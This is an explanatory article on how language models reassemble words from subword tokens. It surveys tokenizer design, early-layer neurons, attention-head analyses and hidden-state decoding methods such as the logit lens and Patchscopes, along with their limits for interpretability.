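# Detokenization in language models: how words are assembled from tokens, and what this means for interpretability and evaluation

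## Why a model has to put words back together

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. The pieces are neither letters nor, as a rule, words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model receives it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a byte, and developers fix the list of permitted tokens before training begins. Many of the cuts fall inside words and names. Researchers use the term detokenization, which dates from 2022, for what they believe happens next: early in its computation, the model combines the tokens of a word or name into one internal representation of the whole. (Engineers use the same term for turning a model's output tokens back into readable text, a much simpler operation and a different subject.)

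Whether and how a model puts words back together matters for understanding its internals. Someone looking for what a model has stored about the Space Needle must choose where in the network to look, and the name is split into several tokens at different positions. It also matters for testing, because two spellings that look nearly alike to a reader can become very different token sequences.

### How the tokenizer cuts

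Byte-pair encoding, the most common way of making a tokenizer, began in 1994 as a file compression method. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to handle rare words in machine translation. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and used a dictionary for any others. Feeding in single characters would have eliminated unknown words, but it would also have made sequences much longer, so the network would have had to carry information over longer distances. Byte-pair encoding is a compromise that keeps frequent strings whole and splits rare ones into smaller pieces.

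The procedure relies only on counting. Suppose a corpus contains "newer" six times, "low" five times, "wider" three times and "lowest" twice. The procedure splits every word into letters, counts each pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most common pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and then counts again.

| Round | Pair joined | Count | low | lowest | newer | wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
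| start | | | l o w | l o w e s t | n e w e r | w i d e r |
| 1 | e + r | 9 | l o w | l o w e s t | n e w er | w i d er |
| 2 | l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e s t | n e w er | w i d er |
| 3 | lo + w | 7 | low | low e s t | n e w er | w i d er |

(In round 2 the pair "o" and "w" is just as common as "l" and "o". Had the tie gone the other way, round 3 would still have produced "low".)

If the counting stops there, the vocabulary consists of the alphabet plus "er", "lo" and "low". To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from its letters and applies the joins in the order it learned them. "Lower", which is not in the corpus, is sensibly split into "low" and "er", the same result that Sennrich and colleagues get from these four words. But "flower" becomes "f", "low" and "er", and "newer", the most frequent word in the corpus, is still in four pieces because the joins stopped too soon. The number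 of joins is the only setting the designer chooses. Real tokenizers use tens of thousands, so common words do end up whole.

Sennrich and colleagues had some reason to hope that the pieces would be meaningful. They looked at 100 rare words in their German training data and found that a translator could work out most of them from smaller parts, including 56 compounds and 21 names. But the procedure counts letters without using their meaning, and they acknowledged that some of its cuts are opaque.

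Llama 2, a family of openly released Meta models on which much of the research into detokenization relies, shows how opaque tokens can be. Its tokenizer, described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), uses byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It splits every number into single digits and any character missing from the vocabulary into bytes. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of how it splits English words. "Northeastern" becomes `_n`, `ort`, `he`, `astern`, where the underscore stands for the preceding space, so neither "north" nor "east" is a token. "Hawaii" takes two tokens (`_Hawai`, `i`), but "hawaii" takes four (`_ha`, `w`, `ai`, `i`). "Patrolling" splits into "pat" and "rolling", which are both English words but unrelated to its meaning.

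Vocabularies have since grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). The paper also notes that most current open models still use byte-pair encoding over bytes or a related tokenizer that falls back on bytes. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries and averages 4.35 bytes, or about as many characters, per token in English. A larger vocabulary splits fewer words, but no vocabulary can include every surname and misspelling.

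A tokenizer splits any given text in only one way, called the canonical split, although other sequences of valid tokens would spell the same text. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical tokenizer that splits "probability" into `_prob` and `ability`. This tokenizer will never produce the sequence that begins `_p`, `r`, `o`, `b`. Researchers can still feed such a non-canonical split to a model directly, as several detokenization experiments do.

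### What the model does with the tokens

Nearly all of these models are decoder transformers. Each token enters as a number that picks out one row of a large table, the embedding. In Qwen3.8-27B, a row is a list of 5,120 numbers. The row for a token such as `he` is the same in every word that contains the token, so it doesn't record the token's neighbours.

The model keeps one such list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the sequence, and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a particular depth is the hidden state. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state at position t after L layers is therefore a plain sum:

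state(t, L) = embedding(t) + [attention(t, 1) + MLP(t, 1)] + … + [attention(t, L) + MLP(t, L)]

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position t, a head computes a weight A(t, s) for each position s up to and including t, according to how well a vector derived from the state at t matches one derived from the state at s. The weights add up to one. The head then passes the states at those positions through a matrix V, averages the results by weight, passes the average through a second matrix O, and adds the outcome to the stream at t:

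head(t) = O · Σ A(t, s) · V · state(s), summed over all s ≤ t

The MLP, also called the feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform features and often retrieve stored facts.

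After the last layer, the model converts the state at position t into probabilities for the token at t + 1. The sum in the attention formula stops at t because, if a position could draw on later ones, the token the model is trained to predict would already be part of its input.

So attention has to help put a word together, because nothing else moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues analyze a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow which. At `astern`, such a model would have no information about the earlier tokens `_n`, `ort` and `he`.

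Papers number layers differently, and an offset of one can matter because assembling a word may take only a few layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) counts from one. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, count from zero, so their "Layer 1" is the model's second layer. Feucht and colleagues also count from zero, so the 32 layers of the smallest Llama 2 model are numbered 0 to 31, but they label the embedding −1 and the final output 32. The sections below give the convention wherever it makes a difference.

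### Where a whole word can first appear

Because no position draws on later ones, if two texts agree up to position t, the model's states at t are identical at every depth, however the texts continue. This can be proved layer by layer. Before the first layer, the state at position t is just the embedding of token t. In each layer, attention at t draws only on states at positions up to t, and the MLP draws only on position t. So if the state at every position depends only on tokens up to that position before a layer, the same is true after it, and therefore after every layer.

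Feucht and colleagues mention the names "Space Needle", "Space Jam" and "Space Station". Given the same preceding text, the model is in the same state at "Space" in all three cases, so computation at that position cannot link Seattle to one name and not the others. The same holds for `_n`, `ort` and `he`. All the tokens of a word are available only at its last token.

This limits what the model can distinguish, but the model can still guess. Feucht and colleagues point out that after `_The`, `_E` and `iff`, a model may well already represent the Eiffel Tower, since so few other phrases begin that way.

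There is a subtler difficulty at the other end of the word. Most present-day tokenizers mark where a word begins, by attaching the preceding space to its first token, and leave its end unmarked. After "She saw the" and `_mark`, the word may be finished, or the next token may be `er` and the word "marker". Pimentel and Meister show that the usual way of computing a word's probability, which is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, goes wrong for this reason. The correct value is

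p(word) = p(its tokens) × p(a new word starts after it) ÷ p(a new word starts before it)

with every term conditional on the preceding text. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that without a correction the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than one. The original scheme of Sennrich and colleagues had a symbol for the end of a word and so did not raise the problem. With the tokenizers now in use, the state at a word's last token can reflect every letter of the word but not the fact that the word is over.

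The argument establishes only the earliest position where the model could build the whole word. The model might not build it there or anywhere, since later positions could in principle draw on the fragments separately, as needed. But there is reason to expect assembly at the last token rather than later, because the model has to predict the next token from the state at that position, and what is likely to follow "northeastern" depends on the whole word and hardly at all on `astern`. Some research now assumes this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of what hidden states record about words and their inflections, uses the state at the last token to represent any split word, based on earlier findings.

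### Probes, and three claims to keep apart

Many of those findings come from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from hidden states alone. A linear probe multiplies the state by a matrix, adds a constant to each score and picks the answer with the highest score. If it does well on examples held back from its training, this suggests that the states contain the information in an accessible form.

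Barez and colleagues explain why even this interpretation needs care. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, such as word frequency, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If a probe fails, the information may still be present, because the probe may be too simple to extract it. Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is decodable, not that later layers use it.

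This matters for how one reads the literature on detokenization. Busigin and Pinter write that a model given a split word "must internally reconstruct a single representation" of it. That short statement contains, or at least invites, three claims that call for different evidence:

(a) Whole-word representations exist inside the model.

(b) Identifiable components in the early layers build these representations, and later computation uses them.

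(c) The boundaries that the tokenizer imposes are what makes this machinery necessary.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue for (a) and for a particular version of (b). They use the example of "unhappiness", split into "un", "h" and "appiness". They propose that attention carries information from the first two tokens to the last, and that the feed-forward layers then retrieve the whole word from an inner lexicon, which includes words missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary. Probes and other ways of reading hidden states can support (a) but can't settle (b), because a model might contain a whole-word representation without using it. To test (b), researchers have to alter the model's internals and observe what changes.

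Claim (c) is about causes, and proving the other two claims would not establish it. If every model studied has a tokenizer that splits words, finding assembly in all of them does not show that the splitting causes it. There is also some reason to doubt (c). Feucht and colleagues count "Neil Young" and "break a leg" among the units of meaning that a model may have to recognise as wholes, and a tokenizer that cut only at spaces would still split both. Perhaps models have this machinery because language contains more multi-word units than any practical vocabulary can list, and the same machinery also handles split words. If so, a different tokenizer would change how much assembling a model does, and from which pieces, but would not remove the need for it. Testing this requires varying the tokenizer, by training otherwise identical models on differently split text or by using a model that takes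 raw bytes as input.

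## What neurons, early layers and attention weights show on inspection

The term detokenization comes from *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic on making the MLPs of language models easier to understand. Neurons are the entries of the long vector inside an MLP, after the nonlinear function, and a neuron fires on a token when its value for that token is large. In ordinary language models, many neurons fire on several unrelated things. The group had made almost no progress in understanding neurons in the early layers.

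### Neurons for the ends of words

Their remedy was a new nonlinear function, the softmax linear unit. It multiplies each entry of the vector by that entry's softmax, which is its share of the total once every entry has been exponentiated:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large entries then suppress small ones. The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A vector with only one nonzero entry, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while each entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. Training with this function therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron. The change on its own made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, restored the lost performance.

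To find out whether the neurons had become clearer, some of the researchers rated them without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they took one to two minutes to look at about 20 passages on which it fired most strongly and decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64.

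Elhage and colleagues then browsed the larger models and found that many early neurons respond to words the tokenizer had split. One fires on "ing" when the token before it is "Trend". Others respond to only one use of a token. For example, three neurons respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none of them responds to the English word. The group therefore used "de-tokenization" to mean any step from a raw token towards its meaning in context, including joining the pieces of a split word.

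Near the output they found the reverse process, which they called re-tokenization. A model that represents the word "stragglers" still has to output it as three tokens, `st`, `rag` and `glers`. One neuron in the last layer fires on `st` and raises the probability of `rag`. Another fires on `n` and raises the probability of `app`, as in "nappies". They interpret these neurons as converting a word the model already represents into tokens, one at a time. The neurons alone don't establish this, because a neuron that promoted `rag` after every `st` would have much the same effect in a model with no representation of "stragglers".

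Elhage and colleagues said this exploration was neither rigorous nor systematic. After publication they also grew more doubtful about the rating method, because the strongest activations show only whether a neuron responds to one thing when it fires strongly. One worrying example in their paper was a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after the extra LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the result fits the team's suspicion that the LayerNorm was restoring features suppressed by the new activation function by rescaling them.

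The "Trending" neuron may likewise do much more than recognise "Trending". We also can't tell from a few chosen examples how many split words have a neuron like it.

### Many phrases, few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that neurons of this kind also exist in models with an ordinary nonlinear function, but that a neuron rarely responds to only one phrase. They studied seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something quite different together than apart. For each compound, they trained probes that could use only a few neurons, or just one. The contrasting examples kept one of the two words and changed the other, so a neuron that simply responded to "security" would not distinguish "social security"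 from them.

Many single neurons separated the examples almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues recorded them on a much larger body of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated sequences. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model fires on "factors" after "prime", but also on "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Over 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words that begin "Schönhe", which would have misled anyone using the rating method described above.

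A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but the largest of these Pythia models has only about 524,000 neurons. Most pairs never occur, but the useful ones, together with longer sequences and names, still far outnumber the neurons, so a model can't give each its own neuron. It can instead use superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

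Overlap causes interference, because a neuron that fires could mean any of several things. This interference is unusually easy to manage for word sequences, because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position. The model never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" there at the same time, so it can combine several ambiguous neurons to identify the sequence. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other sequences, sometimes more strongly, but these differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence they observed. For example, suppose each neuron has activation 1 on "social security" and 2 on some phrase that the other two don't respond to. The sum is then 3 for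 "social security" and only 2 for each of the other phrases.

The weights are some independent evidence for this scheme. In an idealised version of it, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that a partial match does not make them fire. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two for every neuron in all seven models, and roughly the first quarter of the layers stood out.

They regard this merging of tokens as one of the main functions of early layers. They mention split words (without a preceding space, "Harvard" becomes `Har` and `vard`), but their 21 compounds are phrases like "social security", two ordinary words with a space between them, neither of which the tokenizer has split. These compounds support the idea that early layers combine tokens generally, whether or not a word boundary lies between them. This is some evidence that the tokenizer's splitting of words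 is not the only reason early layers merge tokens.

These findings don't establish that the model uses the neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing gives limited insight into causes. They also studied a neuron that fires on French text, and when they fixed its value at zero, the smallest model's loss on French rose by an average of 8%. They did not test the compound-word neurons this way, so their evidence for those comes only from activations and weights.

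### How much early layers depend on nearby tokens

If early layers mostly assemble words from tokens, the state at a token in those layers should depend on nearby tokens and hardly at all on text further back. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this prediction in December 2023, as a side investigation in a series on how models recall facts about athletes.

They took passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and recorded the residual stream at a given token. Then they cut each passage down to its last five or ten tokens, ran the model again, and compared the two states at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They subtracted the average state first, because a model's states tend to share a large common component that would make any two look alike.

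With five tokens of context, the similarity was high in the early layers, fell fairly gradually over about the first ten layers, levelled off, and rose again in the last layer. It was below 1 even at the start, and ten tokens did not normally bring it close to 1, so the team concluded that the specialisation is "soft". They suggest squaring the similarity for a rough estimate of how much content the two states share, so a similarity of 0.9 would mean about 81%.

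Early states might resemble each other simply because each layer adds little to the residual stream, so the embedding of the current token still dominates. To test this, the team cut the context to the current token alone, preceded by the usual start-of-text marker. Similarity was then much lower than with five tokens, even after the first layer, so neighbouring tokens evidently make a difference from the start.

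The averages hid large differences between kinds of token. With ten tokens of context, similarity after the first layer was extremely high for tokens made of letters and substantially lower for commas, full stops and newlines. Google DeepMind suggest that the model has to combine a fragment such as `astern` with its neighbours before it can do much else with it, whereas at a comma it can start collecting information from further back straight away. They also offer explanations unrelated to words. Models sometimes use an early full stop or newline as a "resting position", with an exceptionally large vector, and cutting the context might turn an ordinary full stop into one. Models may also use a comma to store a summary of the preceding clause, which can be longer than ten tokens.

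The way the categories were defined weakens this contrast. The letter category included every alphabetic token outside a list of 23 common words, so whole words such as "security" would count as well as fragments such as `astern`. The team compiled that list by looking for tokens with unusually low similarity, so the common words' lower scores are unsurprising. The comparison with punctuation does not have this defect, but comparing fragments with whole uncommon words would have been more relevant.

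Attention patterns support a similar conclusion about early layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the share of attention going to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. The bias towards nearby positions is strong in early layers and weakens with depth.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In their main experiment, Lad and colleagues removed one layer or swapped two adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then ran the models without retraining them. This goes beyond inspection, but it treats each layer as a single block, so it cannot identify the parts that assemble words.

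When layers were deleted or swapped, models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which counts only the token that a model ranks first. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations there hardly matters. The 72 to 95% range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or moving it broke every model, regardless of size or family. The broken models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than repeating one. In some models, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

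Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages, based on this pattern and on further measurements of a wider set of models that eventually included Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and entities | Severe damage from deletion or swapping; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning improve, but next-token predictions are still vague |
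| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what is no longer needed and settle the final probabilities | Neurons that suppress particular tokens are most common; MLP outputs grow |

Neurons in the later stages seem to act in groups, much as the compound-word neurons do. Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens, to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of promoting neurons did better than probes on any single neuron. Re-tokenization may therefore also depend less on dedicated neurons than the "stragglers" example suggests.

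The collapse without the first layer is weak evidence for detokenization specifically. Lad and colleagues interpret that layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts each token into the form that the rest of the network expects, and they think tokens are joined immediately afterwards. If so, a model without its first layer fails because every later layer receives unfamiliar input, and it would fail even on text with no split words. Their claim that the first layer depends only on the current token is true of Pythia's first MLP, because Pythia runs the attention and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so the MLP receives nothing from neighbouring tokens. It is not true of first-layer attention, which can draw on every earlier position. The DeepMind test also detected an effect of neighbouring tokens after a single layer.

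The measurements are also averages over a million tokens, which Lad and colleagues acknowledge may hide effects specific to certain kinds of token. The deletion experiment includes no comparison between split and unsplit words.

A study of single attention heads comes closer to such a comparison. It used sequences of 16 tokens in which the last four spelled one word, such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate", and control sequences that did not end in a split word. In Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, one early head (layer 2, head 5) carries information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token. The last token attends most strongly to the word's first token, and the control sequences show no such pattern. The study calls this a subjoiner head, a term from earlier work.

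### Splitting attention into six terms

An attention pattern on selected words doesn't show why the head attends where it does. When the current token is `iens`, the head may favour `_sap` because the two form a word, or because `_sap` is the previous token. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations for the first layer of GPT-2, mostly without running the model.

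They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its design makes the separation possible. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the embedding of whatever token stands there. If e(t) is the token embedding at position t and p(t) the position embedding, then, after LayerNorm, the first attention layer receives

x(t) = (e(t) + p(t)) / σ(t)

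where σ(t) measures the spread of the numbers in e(t) + p(t). (LayerNorm does a little more than this, but the rest is linear, and Kamoda and colleagues absorb it into the weights that follow.) Each head then scores every earlier position s, and the current one, by

score(t, s) = x(t) · W · x(s) + b · x(s)

where the matrix W and the vector b are particular to the head. To get attention weights, the head divides the scores by 8, exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to one. The full formula has one more term, which depends only on t. It raises all the scores at t equally, so it cancels out.

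Because x is a sum of a token part and a position part, multiplying out gives exactly six terms.

| Term | Formula | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | e(t) W e(s) / σ(t)σ(s) | High, in some heads, for tokens that form a word or name |
| Position–position | p(t) W p(s) / σ(t)σ(s) | Wavy, but high for nearby positions |
| Position–token | p(t) W e(s) / σ(t)σ(s) | Small contribution |
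| Token–position | e(t) W p(s) / σ(t)σ(s) | Small contribution |
| Token alone | b e(s) / σ(s) | Higher for rare tokens in several heads |
| Position alone | b p(s) / σ(s) | Rises steadily towards recent positions |

The token–token term measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, regardless of their positions (apart from a slight effect through σ). The embeddings are fixed, so anyone with the weights can compute it for every pair in the vocabulary. Kamoda and colleagues took words and names that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in two, kept the second token, and ranked all 50,257 possible first tokens by this term. For `iens`, the top token in heads 4 and 7 is `_sap`, giving "sapiens", and the second in head 7 is `Al`, giving "Aliens". For `yo`, the top token in heads 3 and 7 is `Tok`, giving "Tokyo".

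Names and phrases show the same pattern. With `_Korea` as the second token, head 7 ranks `_North` first and `_South` third. With `_chloride`, its high-ranking tokens include `_aluminum`, `_copper` and `_sodium`. The affinity extends across spaces, as it does for the compound words in Pythia.

These are chosen examples, so Kamoda and colleagues also scored every head across the whole vocabulary. For each second token they compared the ranking with a count of which tokens actually precede it in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The result is an AUROC, a standard measure of how well a ranking separates two groups. It is 1 if tokens that do precede the second token all rank above those that don't, and about 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. Here frequent pairs weigh more than rare ones. The averages over all second tokens were:

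| Head | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Only some heads clearly favor tokens that commonly occur together. Head 1's token–token term is instead highest when the two tokens are identical, and attending from `iens` to another `iens` does not help build "sapiens".

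The score is an imperfect measure of detokenization because it counts pairs such as "of the" as much as the pieces of a word. A head could score well by favouring common neighbours. Head 4 matches `iens` with `_sap` and `tarian` with `Liber`, yet its average score is a modest 0.69. The scores therefore help identify the likely heads, but they don't measure how many split words those heads join.

### Position, and what the weights leave open

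Affinity between tokens isn't enough, because an occurrence of `_sap` 300 tokens earlier would not be part of the current word. The head must also favour the token immediately before the current one. In GPT-2, the two purely positional terms produce this preference. The position-alone term rises almost linearly from the start of the text, and since a head cannot attend beyond the current token, the most recent positions always score highest on this term. The position–position term oscillates but is also high near the current position. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and converted the sum into attention weights, most of the weight fell on the last few tokens. The oscillations nearly disappeared because exponentiation magnifies the lead of the highest scores. Nothing in GPT-2's design favours nearby tokens, so the model must have learned this preference in training.

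A word fragment directly before its continuation therefore gets more attention because of both its identity and its position. In a random sample of token pairs, head 7's token–token term ranged from about −35 to 31. After the division by 8, a token at the top of that range would get about 3,800 times the attention of one at the bottom, all else being equal.

Kamoda and colleagues checked the positional prediction on real text, at position 500. Head 7 put most of its attention on the nearest tokens, much as the two terms predict. Head 1 didn't match the prediction, and they attribute this to its strong attention to identical tokens, which outweighs the effect of position.

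Kamoda and colleagues also removed each of the six terms in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. The three terms just described all mattered, but so did the token-alone term. In head 7, this term has a correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens attract more attention there whatever the current token is. The researchers do not count this as directly related to detokenization, but it means the head with the best score for matching tokens also has a separate bias that would draw attention to rare tokens.

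One gap in the explanation is that the preference for nearby tokens applies at every position, including those occupied by a complete word, which needs no assembly. Kamoda and colleagues conclude that some "switch" ought to turn this preference off for single-token words, and they leave the search for it to future work. In GPT-2, the first position of a text has a σ so large that it can attract exceptional amounts of attention. That might let a head attend there harmlessly, although in longer texts nearby tokens score higher than the first position. A comparison by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that models do treat split and single-token words differently. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, tokens that complete a split word attend to its earlier tokens significantly more, in layers 1 and 2, than single-token words attend to the tokens before them.

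A larger gap is that the six terms determine only where a head attends. The information it copies depends on the matrices V and O, and how that information is used depends on the MLP and the later layers. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis makes it likely that information about `_sap` reaches the position of `iens`, but it does not show that this produces a representation of "sapiens", or that anything later in the model would change without it.

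The method also depends on details of GPT-2's architecture. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which acts inside the attention computation and leaves no separate position vector to split off. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also have no bias terms in their linear layers, so they lack the two terms that contain b. Kamoda and colleagues expect early layers other than the first to contribute too, even in GPT-2. In other models, the first layer may be the wrong place to look. Busigin and Pinter found an early assembly mechanism in twelve models from eight families, but its depth varies with how a model encodes position.

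## Reading whole words out of hidden states

When a word is split into several tokens, researchers can take the hidden state at its last token and try to turn it back into text. If they recover the whole word, that is evidence for claim (a), that the model has internal representations of whole words.

### Two ways to turn a vector into text

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats a hidden state from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer. A model ordinarily scores each candidate w for the next token by multiplying its final state by a row u(w) of an output matrix. The lens does the same with an earlier state h:

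score(w) = u(w) · h

The top-scoring tokens are a provisional guess at what comes next. Detokenization concerns the current word, so Kaplan and colleagues replaced the output matrix with the table of input embeddings:

score(w) = e(w) · h

Suppose "cats" enters the model as `ca` and `ts`. Before the first layer, the state at the second position is the embedding of `ts`, so the lens should return `ts`. If it returns `cats` at a later layer, the state has moved towards an embedding that was not in the input. The result depends on which table the lens uses. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tried both on the last-token states of multi-token words. Among 13,571 candidates, a word's single-token partner had a median rank of 7 with the embedding table and 96 with the ordinary logit lens.

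With either table, the lens can return only single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A related lens returns `black` among its top ten tokens in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, but it cannot distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee".

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets around this limit by having a language model put the vector into words. The researcher runs the model on a source text and saves one hidden state. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, and lets the model continue writing. The second prompt doesn't include the source text, so anything specific to that text in the output must have come through the saved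 vector. The logit lens is a special case in which the saved state is inserted at the last layer, so only the output matrix acts on it.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt with three examples of a name followed by a short description, and then the placeholder. They inserted the last-token state of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama. (They count layers from one.)

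| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates |

The descriptions draw on more distant tokens as depth increases. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with 200 very popular and 200 obscure entities. The descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less so, and obscure entities scored much lower throughout. They suspect that the placeholder contaminates the output when the saved state is inserted at a deep layer, because the placeholder's own states remain in the layers below and later tokens can still attend to them. The later decline therefore need not mean that the model loses information about the entity.

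### Shuffled words, split words and typos

Kaplan and colleagues applied these tools to single words, mostly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They first tested whether the states at the ends of real words differ from those at the ends of meaningless ones. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens from Project Gutenberg books and made non-words by shuffling the tokens, keeping each in a typical position, so that "ing" still tended to come last. Their probe labelled each new state as word or non-word according to the four most similar states in its training set. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13.

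To test whether the probe only detects tokens that often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues ran it on the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens, where accuracy reached only 61%. They conclude that the signal depends on the word being complete.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the second-to-last token of a three-token word follows only one other token of the word, while the last token follows two. But the last token of a two-token word also follows only one, and 53% of the words had two tokens. Even if the probe had made no mistakes on longer words, it would have needed about 79% accuracy on two-token items to reach 89% overall (assuming that the non-words had the same mix of lengths). So the amount of available text can't explain the whole gap. The probe can't show whether the hidden states encode that a sequence is a word or only that it is common, since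 the non-words are sequences that were rare or absent in the model's training data. Its mistakes, such as classing "Unitarianism" as a non-word and "nonwith" as a word, are consistent with either explanation.

The next experiment tested whether the hidden state identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, split them at random into two to five tokens, and fed them to the model after the 100 tokens that preceded them in a Wikipedia article. They then applied the logit lens, using input embeddings, to the last token's hidden state. From about layer 8, the closest embedding was usually that of the original word. The match rate peaked at more than 80% of words around layer 15, and 93.2% of words matched in at least one layer. A random guess would succeed once in 32,000 tries. The rates were only slightly lower without the preceding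 text, so the model was not simply inferring the word from the article.

Typos make the task harder because the tokens no longer spell the word. Kaplan and colleagues swapped two letters, deleted one or inserted one. For example, "development" with an extra "f" became `dev`, `elf`, `op`, `ment`. The lens still recovered the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in 66% of cases in at least one layer. This is hard to explain as the model joining up letters, which would give "develfopment" here. The hidden state has moved towards a word the model has learned, even though that word isn't in the text.

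### Words that have no token

All the words in the lens experiments have an entry in the vocabulary, so the model may have learned them from that entry. To test words without one, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes with the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing the embedding of X with the last-token state of a word such as "unhappiness". A trial succeeded only if the model wrote out all the word's tokens. With states from layers 5 to 7, it did so for 64% of words. For 77.4% of words, it succeeded with the state from at least one layer.

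In training, the model receives only rows of its embedding table as input. Yet it can repeat a word from a layer-5 state placed at the input, which suggests that the state has roughly the form of an embedding. The vector need not contain the word's full spelling, only enough information to distinguish it from other words the model might write. Once the model has written `_n`, `ort` and `he`, for example, it may be able to predict `astern` from the rules of English.

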